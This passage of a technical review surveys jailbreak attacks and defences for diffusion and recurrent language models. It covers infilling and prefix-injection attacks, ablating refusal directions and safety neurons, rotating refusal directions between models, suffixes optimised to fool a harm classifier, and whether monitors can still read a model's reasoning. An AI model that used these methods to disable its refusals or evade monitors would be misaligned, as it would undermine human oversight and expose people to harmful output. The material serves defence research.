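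When the model finishes its first block of 32 tokens, a small classifier checks its activations. If the classifier detects a risk, the software remasks the whole block and 80 per cent of the prompt, and the model generates the block again with steering. Remasking most of the prompt seems to remove the details an attack relies on. On Dream, raising the share of the prompt that is remasked from 60 to 100 per cent cut the success rate of infilling attacks from 77.9 to 26.5 per cent, while refusals of harmless XSTest questions rose only from 13.2 to 17.0 per cent.

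On LLaDA, the full method reduced the success rate of the infilling attack on JailbreakBench from 85.5 to 63.4 per cent, and that of the role-play attack from 32.7 to 0.7 per cent. On Dream, the infilling rate stayed at about 36 per cent, averaged across judges whose ratings differed widely. Without a defence, Llama-Guard-4 put Dream's rate at 64.3 per cent and gpt-oss put it at 7.3 per cent. An earlier version of the paper reported an average success rate of 0.64 per cent on Dream with AdvBench requests, but the later results suggest that this figure is not typical.

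The classifier almost always ranked harmful drafts above harmless ones (0.988 on LLaDA, where 1 is perfect). If it is nearly that accurate under infilling, the repair step is the weak point, and a service would be safer discarding the answer than asking the model to rewrite it.

### What a monitor can see in a half-filled answer

After each step, software can inspect the tokens kept so far, the predictions for the blanks and the network's activations. The tokens alone can be hard to interpret, because a guard trained on complete sentences has had little training on text like "Tomorrow ▢ be ▢ and warm". The software can fill the blanks with the current predictions, but the resulting text is rough in the early steps.

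A monitor can read the model's activations from the start of generation. In *D²-Monitor*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe, a weighted sum of activations, to recognise harmful requests. Probes that used every denoising step usually did better than one that used only the last. The probe was least reliable when its score stayed near the boundary between safe and harmful for many steps. Its F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms, was about 30 points lower on runs with the most steps near the boundary than on runs with the fewest. Their monitor therefore counts these steps and passes difficult cases to a larger probe.

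The labels in this experiment describe the user's request, so the experiment doesn't show that the probe can recognise harm in the answer. The monitor also counts hesitation over the whole run, which makes it better suited to checking an answer before release than to stopping generation early.

Some signals are available before the model writes anything. One is Bach and colleagues' comparison of refusal and compliance words. Lists of ten automatically chosen words worked about as well as their handwritten lists. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) also looks for signs of jailbreaks in the model's states before decoding. A2D, described in the previous section, builds a similar signal into the model through its end marker.

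### The cost of checking every step

Suppose a diffusion model generates 256 tokens in 16 steps. Excluding the prompt, the network processes all 256 positions at each step, or 4,096 in total. A guard model that checks an autoregressive answer as it is generated can cache its earlier computation and process each new token once, for a total of 256 tokens. A guard checking a diffusion draft has to process the whole draft again each time, because new tokens can appear anywhere in it. If the guard is as large as the model it guards, the extra computation is as follows.

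| What the software checks | Number of checks | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|
| Finished text, with a guard model | 1 | 6% |
| Every fourth draft, with a guard model | 4 | 25% |
| Every draft, with a guard model | 16 | 100% |
| Every draft, with a small probe | 16 | Under 0.01% |

A guard one-eighth the size would add about 12.5 per cent if it checked every draft. The probe needs so little computation because it uses activations the model has already computed, and Liu and colleagues' whole monitor has at most 0.93 million parameters. The overhead also depends on the number of steps, since one guard check adds 0.4 per cent to a 256-step answer but 25 per cent to a four-step one.

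Using few steps also delays the first check. In this example, the sampler keeps 16 tokens, or 6 per cent of the answer, in the first step. In Yamabe and Sakuma's tests, LLaDA usually failed to recover when that proportion of the answer was harmful tokens, so the software can discard the draft but shouldn't rely on the model to repair it.

Lee and Han measured the trade-off with 128 tokens and 128 steps. On Dream, infilling succeeded on 59.3 per cent of requests when they checked a quarter of the way through, and on 76 per cent when they checked at the end and tried to repair the answer. On LLaDA, one check added 19.5 per cent to the computation. Checking after every block added 39.4 per cent and lowered the success rate only from 59.3 to 52.6 per cent. Most of the added computation probably comes from rewriting blocks, since the classifier is tiny.

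Early checks may add little benefit for a service that only needs to block harmful answers. At the speed Inception reports for Mercury 2.5, a 256-token answer takes about a quarter of a second, so the service could wait for the finished text and run one guard check with very little delay.

### Attacks that did not adapt

The main tests of DiffuGuard, the Safety-Aware Denoiser, its selective version and Lee and Han's method all used existing attacks that did not change in response to the defence. The tests of Self-reminder and perplexity filters on diffusion models did too. Liu and colleagues tested their monitor on labelled collections of prompts, and Bach and colleagues did not optimise any attack against their detector.

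*Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) finds that other detectors are brittle when they read a single layer, or compare activations with a fixed refusal direction, and the attacker knows about them. The attacker can move the harmful signal to a part of the network that the detector doesn't read. Lee and Han's classifier reads a single layer, and DiffuGuard's audit reads only the output layer, so both could have this weakness.

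A fair test would give the attacker the same access as a customer. The attacker would see which answers the service blocks and could revise both the request and any fixed text, within a set number of attempts. Researchers would then report how often the attack succeeded and how many harmless forms the defence blocked or damaged.

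## Refusal signals inside diffusion models, and what they inherit

A monitor that reads a model's activations needs an internal signal that separates harmful requests from harmless ones. LLaDA can only have learned such a signal during its own diffusion training. Dream started from the weights of Qwen2.5 and DiffusionGemma from those of Gemma 4, so either could have inherited one. If refusal survives the conversion to diffusion, developers can reuse their existing safety training; otherwise, every converted model needs new refusal training and new tests to check it.

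### One direction in LLaDA

Shnaidman, Feiglin and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, looked for a refusal direction in three diffusion models, adapting a method that Arditi and colleagues had used on autoregressive models. At a given layer and position in the prompt, the direction is

v = (μ₊ − μ₋) / ‖μ₊ − μ₋‖

where μ₊ is the average activation over harmful requests that the model refused and μ₋ the average over harmless ones. They used up to 128 requests of each kind, and chose the most effective direction for each model on a separate set.

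The researchers tested whether the models depend on this direction by subtracting its component from every activation, at all layers, positions and denoising steps. This requires control of the running model. They then sent each model JailbreakBench's 100 plain requests. The table gives the percentage of answers that contained a refusal phrase and the percentage that Llama-Guard-2 classified as safe.

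| Model | Refusal phrase, before | Refusal phrase, after | Judged safe, before | Judged safe, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA | 97 | 0 | 99 | 16 |
| LLaDA-1.5 | 98 | 7 | 100 | 19 |
| MMaDA | 26 | 16 | 50 | 31 |

For both LLaDA models, removing one direction undid most of the refusal training. MMaDA adds little evidence because it rarely refused to begin with. PAIR lowered MMaDA's share of safe answers to 29 per cent, about as far as removing the direction did.

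The direction seems to carry more than the wording of a refusal. When Shnaidman and colleagues fixed a compliant opening in LLaDA's answers instead of removing the direction, the refusal phrases disappeared completely, but Llama-Guard-2 still judged 57 per cent of the answers safe. Some of those answers may be unfinished, as one answer they print from LLaDA-1.5 stops almost immediately after the fixed words. A model that stops refusing may still not give a competent answer. With the direction removed, LLaDA-1.5 answered a request about stealing health records with advice on where to put a fire alarm.

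Shnaidman and colleagues describe refusal in these models as approximately one-dimensional, but their test does not support a claim that strong. One direction can be enough to disable refusal even if others also contribute. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) notes that researchers still disagree about the number of dimensions in language models generally. Arditi and colleagues found that a single vector could control refusal, but Wollschläger and colleagues later found several independent directions. Searching LLaDA for a second direction, independent of the first, would help settle the question.

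### Why the signal appears before the request

A chat prompt begins with a few fixed tokens, such as a marker that opens the user's turn, followed by the request. Shnaidman and colleagues could extract a working refusal direction from these opening tokens, even though they are identical in every prompt.

This would be impossible in an autoregressive model. The causal mask lets the activation at position i depend only on tokens 1 to i, so if those tokens are the same in every prompt, the activation is too, whatever the user goes on to ask. The two averages are then equal, so μ₊ − μ₋ is zero and gives no direction. This is why researchers working on autoregressive models normally read the direction at the end of the prompt.

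LLaDA has no causal mask, so its first layer already mixes information from the request into the activations of the tokens before it, and each later layer can add more. By the middle of the network, the activation of an opening marker can therefore depend on whether the request that follows is harmful.

Directions read from tokens before the request worked almost as well as those read from tokens after it. Removing the earlier direction left 19 per cent of LLaDA's answers safe, compared with 16 per cent for the later one. The figures were 20 and 19 per cent for LLaDA-1.5, and 25 and 31 per cent for MMaDA. This gives a monitor another fixed position to check, which doesn't move when the request gets longer. It doesn't let the monitor act sooner, because the software has the whole prompt before generation starts.

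The early readout comes from the attention pattern, so other diffusion models may lack it. According to the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report*, DiffusionGemma encodes its prompt with causal attention and uses bidirectional attention only within the block it is writing, so its opening tokens should contain no information about the request, as in Gemma 4. A monitor designed to read LLaDA's opening tokens would have to read later tokens in DiffusionGemma.

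### When and where the direction matters

Shnaidman and colleagues also removed the direction during only some of LLaDA's denoising steps. Removing it in the first few steps of each block had a large effect, while removing it in the last few had little. Removing it only in the early steps of the first block worked about as well as doing so in every block. This agrees with the evidence from priming and A2D that most of LLaDA's safety behaviour occurs in the earliest steps.

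Most of the effect came from changing the activations of the prompt tokens, and changing only those of the answer tokens did almost nothing. LLaDA seems to represent the decision to refuse mainly at the prompt tokens, which the blanks then access through attention. Lee and Han's defence, described in the previous section, pushes activations towards safety only at the blanks. It might work better if it also changed the activations of the prompt tokens, but this needs testing because strengthening a refusal is different from removing one.

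Refusals depended mostly on the middle and later layers. Changing only the first half of the network barely affected refusals.

The direction also worked across languages. Shnaidman and colleagues machine-translated the requests into Chinese, because LLaDA's pretraining data was mostly English, Chinese and code.

| Direction learned from | Tested on | Judged safe, before | Judged safe, after |
|---|---|---|---|
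| English requests | Chinese requests | 99 | 31 |
| Chinese requests | English requests | 100 | 9 |

The published baselines may be swapped, because LLaDA's answers to the English requests scored 99 in the main test, not 100, but that would hardly change the result. A direction learned in one language removed most refusals in the other, so it can't depend mainly on particular English or Chinese words. A monitor built from English examples therefore has some chance of working on Chinese requests without new data. However, this is an easy case because both languages featured heavily in LLaDA's training, and the result may not extend to languages that were rare in its training data.

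### What the failed copy into Llama-3 means

Shnaidman and colleagues then took the direction from LLaDA and, without adapting it, removed it from the autoregressive Llama-3-8B. This had no measurable effect on refusals or on Llama-Guard-2's scores. They conclude that the direction reflects how diffusion models in particular represent safety.

I don't think removing LLaDA's refusal direction from Llama-3 can show whether the two models represent refusal differently. The models learned their weights separately, and nothing in training makes the thousandth number in one model's activations correspond to the thousandth number in the other's. Both might represent refusal in the same way but along different axes. Their activations have 4,096 dimensions, and two random directions in a space that size typically have a cosine similarity of about 1/√4096, or 0.016. If LLaDA's direction is effectively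 random relative to Llama-3's, removing it would leave Llama-3's own refusal direction almost unchanged.

The same failure would be likely between two separately trained autoregressive models, but the experiment doesn't include that control. Researchers can try to align the two models' activations by rotation before copying a direction, which the next section covers. A more direct approach is to choose two models that already share their axes because one started from the other's weights.

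### Refusal units that survive conversion

Dumitrescu, Lek and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion LLMs as Targets and Adversaries*, looked for "safety neurons" in Dream and Fast-dLLM, two diffusion models that started from Qwen2.5. They examined individual units in the feed-forward parts of the network, which process each token separately after attention. They call a unit a safety neuron if its activity while the model reads the prompt helps to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, and if the model needs that unit in order to refuse.

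LLaDA and the two converted models all contain units that influence refusals. Refusal training therefore seems to concentrate in a small part of the network, whether the model learned by diffusion or from left to right. The researchers partly chose the size of that part, because they kept a fixed share of the units in each layer (the top 0.8 per cent, for example). The more important finding is that such a small share had a large influence on refusals.

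They also report substantial overlap between the units in Qwen2.5 and those in its diffusion descendants. Conversion keeps the network's layout, so each unit in Qwen2.5 has an exact counterpart in Dream and the two can be compared directly. Disabling the counterparts of units found in Qwen2.5 had 84 per cent as much effect on Dream's rate of harmful answers as disabling the units found in Dream itself. Anyone who can modify such a model while it runs can disable most of its refusals through a few units, and can find those units by studying its autoregressive parent.

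This result is consistent with the failed copy into Llama-3. Dream shares its axes with Qwen2.5 because it started from Qwen2.5's weights, whereas LLaDA and Llama-3 never had axes in common. Shared weights explain the difference better than architecture does, since both experiments crossed between diffusion and autoregressive models.

It is less certain that Dream inherited refusal itself. Dumitrescu and colleagues selected the units by comparing harmful and harmless prompts, so some may simply respond to harmful subjects. A model could acquire such units from ordinary text, before any refusal training. Dream could therefore have inherited the ability to recognise harmful requests, then learned to refuse them during its own instruction tuning. Studying Dream after its conversion but before its instruction tuning would separate the two possibilities.

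The usual conversion methods don't guarantee that either would survive. *Don't Retrain, Align* (2026) notes that these methods mainly adapt the training objective, attention pattern, masking and sampling. It proposes also keeping the new model's internal representations close to those of a frozen copy of the original. Developers who want to keep the original model's refusals have good reason to try this, but matching representations on ordinary text may not preserve behaviour that only harmful requests trigger.

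The units might also be useful to a monitor. A weighted sum of their activity in LLaDA separated jailbreak prompts from harmless ones perfectly, scoring 1.0 where chance is 0.5. That test was probably too easy, because the harmless prompts were reasoning questions, which differ from jailbreaks in subject and style as well as in harm. Harmless requests that sound dangerous, like those in XSTest, would be a better test.

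### What Dream's low rates show

Dream refuses plain harmful requests more reliably than LLaDA. Dream's initialization from Qwen2.5 may explain this, but the models also differ in pretraining data and instruction tuning, and comparing only these two can't separate the causes.

Other converted models make the simple explanation less likely. On the unmodified models, Dumitrescu and colleagues measured attack success rates of 1.9 per cent for Dream, 2.6 per cent for LLaDA and 7.0 per cent for Fast-dLLM. LLaDA, which has no autoregressive parent, falls between Dream and Fast-dLLM, which share one. These differences are small, but together with Dream-Coder's much higher rate, they suggest that autoregressive weights are neither necessary for a low rate nor enough to produce one.

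Whatever Dream inherited from its left-to-right parent also failed to protect it against infilling. The reason may be that conversion mainly preserves the ability to recognize harmful requests. Infilling doesn't change the prompt, so the model can still recognize a harmful request, but to refuse it, the model must fit a refusal around the fixed words, which its parent never had to learn.

A direct comparison between Dream and Qwen2.5 is missing. Researchers would need to test the exact version of Qwen2.5 that Dream started from, Dream immediately after conversion, and the finished model. If the rate were already low after conversion, inheritance from Qwen2.5 would be the best explanation. If it fell only with instruction tuning, Dream's training examples would be a more likely explanation than inheritance.

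### DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4

DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4 are the closest thing to a matched pair that the public can download. They have the same size and underlying network, and DiffusionGemma was converted from Gemma 4 after all of Gemma 4's safety training. The conversion used less than 10 per cent as many training tokens as Gemma 4. Its reinforcement learning stage adapted Gemma 4's data to improve capabilities such as helpfulness, mathematical reasoning, coding and instruction following. The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* doesn't mention refusals among these goals.

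The report also doesn't compare the two models' safety. It compares them on 20 benchmarks, none of which measures refusals or harmful answers, and its list of known limitations covers matters such as repeated words and shorter reasoning. Google's model card, *diffusiongemma 26B A4B it*, discusses safety but gives no figures. It states that testing without safety filters found "minimal policy violations" and that unjustified refusals stayed low, and it compares the model with the older Gemma 3 and 3n. Part of the wording may come from Gemma 4's card, because the card refers to results "across all model sizes" and DiffusionGemma has only one size.

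Google has published no figures comparing the safety of DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4 in either document. The statement on the card is some evidence that DiffusionGemma refuses most plain harmful requests, but it can't show whether the conversion weakened refusals, strengthened them or had no effect. The missing comparison matters because the model's page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, showed almost two million downloads in a month.

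The capability scores can't fill that gap, because the conversion affected different abilities unevenly. The scores are percentages, measured with the models' reasoning mode on.

| Benchmark | Gemma 4 | DiffusionGemma, left to right | DiffusionGemma, by diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 (competition mathematics) | 88.3 | 84.2 | 69.1 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 82.3 | 79.8 | 73.2 |
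| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 96.7 | 96.6 | 96.3 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 98.7 | 97.2 | 97.4 |

Refusal could remain largely stable, as instruction following did, or decline, as competition mathematics did when it lost 19 points. DiffuCoder's refusals changed sharply when its developers trained it further on code, which is a reason not to assume that refusal will remain stable.

The middle column shows how useful a safety test on this pair would be. On AIME, DiffusionGemma lost 4.1 points when generating text left to right, which reflects the extra training, and another 15.1 when generating by diffusion, which reflects the change in generation method. The same two subtractions would work for refusal rates. A drop in both modes would suggest that the conversion had eroded Gemma 4's safety training, while a drop only in diffusion mode would suggest that the training was intact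 but had less effect under diffusion sampling. Copying Gemma 4's refusal direction into DiffusionGemma would also be a fair version of the Llama-3 experiment, because these two models' activation spaces share the same axes.

One safety-related study compares the pair, but it concerns monitoring. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, examines whether people can still follow what the model is doing. From one denoising step to the next, DiffusionGemma passes a draft and, for every position, a list of numbers computed from its latest predictions. Nobody can read these numbers directly.

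In the diffusion model, the longest chain of computation that passes through no readable state is up to 28.6 times as long as in Gemma 4 if the numbers passed between denoising steps count as unreadable. But limiting those numbers to information about the eight most likely tokens at each position didn't lower scores on mathematics, science and coding tests. If the intermediate steps count as readable, the ratio falls to 1.1.

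Engels and colleagues also tested how well a monitor could extract information from the written reasoning of Gemma 4 and DiffusionGemma, and found the two similarly easy to monitor. A monitor that reads Gemma 4's reasoning for signs of misuse therefore has a good chance of working on DiffusionGemma. The researchers warn that this depends on details of DiffusionGemma's design, particularly a step that keeps the numbers close to those for real words. Future models with a different design, or with much more reinforcement learning, could be harder to read.

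## Refusal in Mamba, other recurrent models and hybrids

Dream's activations have the same axes as those of its transformer parent, Qwen2.5. Falcon-Mamba, RWKV-6 and Zamba2 learned their weights without such a parent, so their activations share no axes with a transformer's. They also carry most or all of their context in a recurrent state. Researchers have to align the two sets of activations before they can test whether these models refuse in the same way as transformers.

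### The refusal direction, and a first test on recurrent models

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. They computed each model's refusal direction from 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. If r is that direction scaled to length 1, removing it from an activation x gives

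x′ = x − (r · x) r

Removing r from an activation with a component of 3 along r reduces that component to 0 and leaves everything at right angles to r unchanged. When r was removed throughout the network, the models mostly stopped refusing JailbreakBench's requests. Adding r had the opposite effect. Gemma 7B, for example, refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

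All 13 models were transformers, so the result could have depended on attention. Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) ran an early test on models without attention in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*. They gave Mamba 2.8B and RWKV-5 7B general chat training, then computed a steering vector for each of seven behaviours, including refusal. Using questions with two possible answers, they measured how much adding the vector changed the model's probability of choosing the answer that showed the behaviour.

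The refusal vector had little or no effect on Mamba, but the same was true of a transformer of similar size trained on the same text. The vector had a smaller effect on RWKV-5 than on Llama-2-7B-Chat. Paulo and colleagues could also steer both recurrent models by changing their state, but combining this with ordinary steering had less effect than the sum of the two separate effects.

These results are poor evidence that recurrent models lack a refusal direction. Mamba and RWKV-5 may have learned little about refusing from general chat data, whereas Llama-2-7B-Chat had dedicated safety training. Choosing between options A and B is also a different task from refusing a request.

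### Where Falcon-Mamba's refusal signal appears

In September 2026, Bosco and Srinivasan returned to the question with models that do refuse. They computed each model's refusal direction at its write site. In simplified form, this is the term f(xₗ) that a layer adds to the running sum xₗ of earlier layers:

xₗ₊₁ = xₗ + f(xₗ)

In Falcon-Mamba, the write site is the output of the state-space layer. In Llama-3.1 and Mistral, it is the output of attention. In RWKV-6, it is the output of the "time-mix" part, which brings in information from earlier tokens. Zamba2 has one write site in its Mamba-2 layers and another in its attention layers.

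Bosco and Srinivasan also trained simple classifiers to recognise harmful requests from different quantities inside Falcon-Mamba. They tested them on pairs of harmful and harmless prompts with similar length and sentence structure, so that the classifiers couldn't rely on wording. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, a classifier using only surface features scored 0.54, and one using the layer's output scored 0.99. Inside the layer, a classifier using the step size Δ, which controls how far each token overwrites the state, scored 0.95, while those using B and C scored 0.79 and 0.78.

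Falcon-Mamba therefore updates its memory differently when a request is harmful, but it doesn't need that difference to refuse. When Bosco and Srinivasan gave Δ the same value for every token, harm remained just as easy to detect at the layer's output. The model refused 23 of 24 harmful requests, compared with 22 before the change.

They recommend computing the refusal direction at the write site, not from the running sum. In a test on jailbroken requests, adding the write-site direction cut Falcon-Mamba's rate of harmful answers to 6 per cent, whether they added it at the write site or to the running sum. A direction computed from the running sum and added with the same strength only garbled the text.

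I think the rule is useful but too strict as a general claim. Arditi and colleagues computed directions from the running sum that worked. Bosco and Srinivasan themselves found that a weak push along a running-sum direction lowered Llama-3.1's rate of harmful answers from 27.5 to 7.5 per cent while the text stayed coherent. The write site's advantage seems to be that its direction works over a wider range of strengths.

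### Why a rotation is stronger evidence than a flexible map

To compare two models, Bosco and Srinivasan sent the same prompts through both. Each prompt gave a pair of activations, x in the source model and y in the target. They then looked for a matrix that turns each x into something close to its y, by minimising

Σ ‖Mxᵢ − yᵢ‖²

They did this with two kinds of map. The first is a flexible map, which can stretch some directions and shrink others, with only a mild penalty on large entries. The second is a rotation, which must satisfy MᵀM = I and so preserves every length and angle.

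A flexible map can create a false match between directions. Suppose the target's refusal direction is vertical, and the map shrinks the horizontal axis to a tenth of its size. The source direction (1, 1) has a cosine of 0.71 with the vertical. The map turns it into (0.1, 1), which has a cosine of 0.995, so a direction only partly aligned with the refusal direction now looks almost identical to it. In practice, Bosco and Srinivasan's flexible maps gave random source directions a cosine of up to 0.515 with the target's refusal direction, while about 0.016 would be typical for two random directions in a space of that size.

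A rotation can't make directions related in the target model if they were unrelated in the source model. So if a rotation fitted on many prompts maps one model's harmful and harmless activations onto the other's, the two sets must already have had a similar shape.

But a rotation can map any single direction onto any other, so matching the two models' refusal directions would prove little by itself. Better evidence comes from prompts not used in the fitting. Bosco and Srinivasan held out one of eight XSTest prompt categories at a time. They trained a harm classifier on Llama-3.1's activations for the other seven, rotated it into Falcon-Mamba and tested it on the held-out category. It averaged 0.95, the same as a classifier trained directly on Falcon-Mamba. On prompts about discrimination, the hardest category, Falcon-Mamba's own classifier fell to 0.78 and the rotated one to 0.75. Both classifiers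 therefore did worse on the same kinds of harm, which would be surprising if the rotation had only found an axis that happened to fit the data.

The match depends on rescaling as well as rotation. Bosco and Srinivasan first rescaled every dimension of each model's activations to a common spread. Without this step, the rotated Llama direction had a cosine of only 0.68 with Falcon-Mamba's own refusal direction, and removing the rotated direction hardly affected refusals. With rescaling, the cosine was 0.998.

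Their control could also be stricter. They fitted rotations on mismatched pairs, with a different prompt for each model, and the classifier's score in Falcon-Mamba fell to 0.33. A score that low suggests the mismatching paired harmful prompts with harmless ones. Pairing each harmful prompt with a different harmful prompt would be more informative. If the rotation still worked, it would be capturing only the broad difference between harmful and harmless prompts, not a detailed correspondence between the models.

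Before any alignment, the Llama and Falcon-Mamba refusal directions had a cosine similarity of 0.01, about what we would expect by chance. This fits the earlier explanation that LLaDA's direction failed in Llama-3 because the two models' axes didn't match.

### Removing a direction learned from a transformer

If the rotated direction controls refusal in the target, removing it should make the target comply with plain harmful requests, while removing a random direction should not. Bosco and Srinivasan applied the same rotation to a random direction, then made it perpendicular to the target's own refusal direction so that it couldn't include any of the refusal signal. Removing a direction requires control of the model while it runs. The figures are the percentage of answers that Llama-Guard-3 judged harmful.

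| Target and write site | Source of direction | Unmodified | Refusal direction removed | Random direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-Mamba | Llama-3.1 | 10.5 | 44.0 | 9.0 |
| Falcon-Mamba | Mistral | 10.5 | 45.0 | 9.5 |
| RWKV-6, time-mix | Llama-3.1 | 3.0 | 54.7 | 32.3 |
| Zamba2, Mamba layers | Llama-3.1 | 8.9 | 93.3 | 22.8 |
| Zamba2, attention layers | Llama-3.1 | 8.9 | 16.7 | 8.9 |

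The result is clearest for Falcon-Mamba. Removing the direction learned from Llama-3.1 weakened refusal about as much as removing Falcon-Mamba's own direction (41.5 per cent), while removing a random direction had no effect. The answers stayed coherent. Llama-3.1, an attention-based model, and Falcon-Mamba, a state-space model, seem to have learned closely related representations of refusal.

The evidence for transfer from Mamba to transformers is weaker. A refusal direction transferred from Falcon-Mamba to Llama-3.1 raised the rate of harmful answers from 2.5 to 79.0 per cent, compared with 8.0 per cent for a random direction, but that test used the flexible map. When Bosco and Srinivasan used a rotation to transfer Falcon-Mamba's direction to Mistral, only 3 per cent of the answers were coherent, so they don't count that test as evidence.

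The 93.3 per cent for Zamba2 also depends on how strongly the researchers suppressed the refusal direction. For Zamba2 and RWKV-6, they used a push of adjustable strength, and a strong enough push in any direction can break a model. At their first setting for Zamba2's Mamba layers, both the refusal direction and the random one produced a lot of broken text, so they reduced the strength until at least 80 per cent of the answers were coherent. At a still lower strength, where every answer was coherent, the rates were 60 per cent for the refusal direction and 5 per cent for the random one. The effect is therefore not just a result of broken text.

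The same test at Zamba2's attention layers had a small effect that could be due to chance. Bosco and Srinivasan suggest, but haven't directly tested, that the effect was small because only 13 of the model's 81 layers have attention. The refusal signal in each of those layers is about as strong as in a typical Mamba layer, so most of the total signal comes from the Mamba layers. Strengthening the refusal direction in the attention layers still worked well as a defence, so attention can influence refusals in Zamba2.

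### Why the RWKV-6 result is weaker

In RWKV-6, suppressing a random direction raised the rate of harmful answers from 3.0 to 32.3 per cent. That is more than half the rise produced by suppressing the refusal direction, so much of the effect could come from any disturbance to the model. RWKV-6's time-mix output seems unusually sensitive. In a separate test on jailbroken requests, pushing it in a random direction raised the attack success rate from 47.5 to 82.5 per cent, and almost all the text was still coherent.

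The judge may have exaggerated the problem. After the intervention, RWKV-6 often apologised and then either complied or began repeating itself, which makes its answers hard to classify. In a sample checked by the study's two human raters, 17 of 28 answers were harmful with the refusal direction suppressed, but only 1 of 17 with the random direction suppressed. If those proportions are typical, the refusal direction matters much more than the table suggests. However, the 95 per cent interval for the random-direction result is roughly 1 to 27 per cent, and the sample left out answers on which the raters disagreed.

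Bosco and Srinivasan found only one safety-trained version each of RWKV-6 and the 7-billion-parameter Zamba2, so a peculiarity of either model could be mistaken for a property of its architecture.

### How defences perform on Falcon-Mamba

Falcon-Mamba refuses most plain harmful requests, but it has little resistance to simple jailbreaks. Prefix injection, which prompts the model to begin its reply by complying, succeeded on 98 per cent of requests. Bosco and Srinivasan compared several defences against prefix injection, role-play and fictional framing. All three attacks need only chat access.

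Their own defence is a gate with two parts. A small classifier reads the model's activations once, after the prompt. If it detects a harmful request, the software adds the refusal direction u to the output y of eight selected layers for the whole answer:

y′ = y + αu

where α sets the strength. If the classifier detects nothing, the model runs as usual. The first three columns give attack success rates in per cent, and the last gives the percentage of harmless but dangerous-sounding requests that the model refused.

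| Defence | Prefix injection | Fiction | Role-play | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.0 | 87.0 | 81.5 | 12.0 |
| Perplexity filter | 98.0 | 87.0 | 81.5 | 19.0 |
| SmoothLLM | 62.0 | 86.5 | 72.0 | 29.0 |
| Removing harm signal from running sum | 95.0 | 94.5 | 87.5 | 9.0 |
| Conditional steering from running sum | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 12.0 |
| Write-site push on every prompt | 5.0 | 16.5 | 30.0 | 86.0 |
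| Write-site gate | 5.0 | 16.5 | 30.0 | 12.0 |

The perplexity filter stopped none of these attacks because they are ordinary, fluent text. It would presumably do no better on a transformer, so its failure is not evidence that the defence transfers badly. SmoothLLM, which runs several randomly altered copies of the prompt, stopped about a third of the prefix injections but more than doubled the refusals of harmless requests.

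Conditional steering uses the same classifier as the gate but takes its steering direction from the running sum. Its attack success rate of 100 per cent is misleading, because under prefix injection only 10.5 per cent of its answers to harmful requests were coherent, and the judge counted the incoherent ones as harmful. At the best steering strength Bosco and Srinivasan tried, the rate was 41 per cent, still much worse than the gate's 5 per cent.

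The gate also reduced the success rate of prefix injection on other architectures, from 98 to 14 per cent on Mistral, from 25 to 0 on Llama-3.1, and from 31.7 to either 0 or 5 on Zamba2, depending on the write site. On RWKV-6, the rate fell from 47.5 to 27.5 per cent, but the test used only 40 requests and the confidence intervals overlap. On the smaller, 2.7-billion-parameter Zamba2, the reduction at the Mamba layers was much smaller, from 98.3 to 81.7 per cent. On Falcon3-Mamba, a second state-space model, the gate reduced the success rate of fictional framing from 56.0 to 4.5 per cent.

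### What limits the gate

Bosco and Srinivasan also tested a version that returned a stock refusal whenever the same classifier detected harm, and it matched the gate on attack success. On a harder set of harmless requests, the stock-refusal version refused 47.5 per cent and the gate 46.3 per cent, compared with 32.5 per cent for the unmodified model. The push therefore adds no protection beyond what the classifier provides. Bosco and Srinivasan accept this and present the gate as a test of whether the direction controls refusal.

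For a real service, the fixed refusal would be better, because the gate's main results come from answers of only 64 tokens. At 256 tokens, prefix injection succeeded on 17.5 per cent of requests and only 10.5 per cent of the answers were coherent. Weaker pushes kept the text coherent but gave no protection, and no strength tested achieved both.

Role-play attacks expose a related weakness. With the gate on, 169 of 200 answers opened with a disclaimer, up from 13 with it off, but some then returned to character and complied. Strengthening refusal and also suppressing the direction that role-play adds lowered the attack success rate on Falcon-Mamba to 17.5 per cent. However, the same fix raised the rate from 19 to 57 per cent on RWKV-6 and from 0 to 8.3 per cent on Zamba2. The refusal direction transferred to other models much better than this extra correction.

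Attackers can also target the classifier. With access to the weights, Bosco and Srinivasan optimised a suffix to make Falcon-Mamba comply while the push was switched on, but the classifier still detected all 100 requests, and the attack succeeded on 1 per cent. A suffix optimised to evade the classifier hid every harmful request and raised the rate of harmful answers from 6.7 to 95.0 per cent. That version of the classifier averaged over the whole prompt, so harmless-looking tokens could dilute the harmful ones. Giving more weight to the most harmful-looking tokens restored detection, even against a suffix aimed at the new version.

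RWKV-6's classifier detected every plain harmful request but none inside a well-known role-play prompt, which was used without any optimisation. A classifier taken from Llama-3.1 missed them too, which suggests that the role-play changes RWKV-6's activations and doesn't just exploit one badly trained classifier.

### Detecting jailbreaks from Mamba's activations

Other researchers have looked for signs of jailbreaks in Mamba without trying to steer it. Kadali and Papalexakis (2025), in *Do Internal Layers of LLMs Reveal Patterns for Jailbreak Detection?*, collected activations from 400 jailbreak and ordinary prompts. They compressed each prompt's activations into a short list of numbers and gave these to simple classifiers. (They refer to the model as Mamba-2, but the weights they cite belong to the original Mamba with 2.8 billion parameters.)

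The best F1 score, 94.2 per cent, came from the output of the state-space part of layer 32, halfway through the network. Early layers scored between 76 and 79 per cent, and the last layers about 80. The best score for GPT-J, an older transformer, was 94.5 per cent, though on a different number of prompts. In the middle of the network, the state-space output was also more informative than the complete layer output, which fits Bosco and Srinivasan's advice to use the write site.

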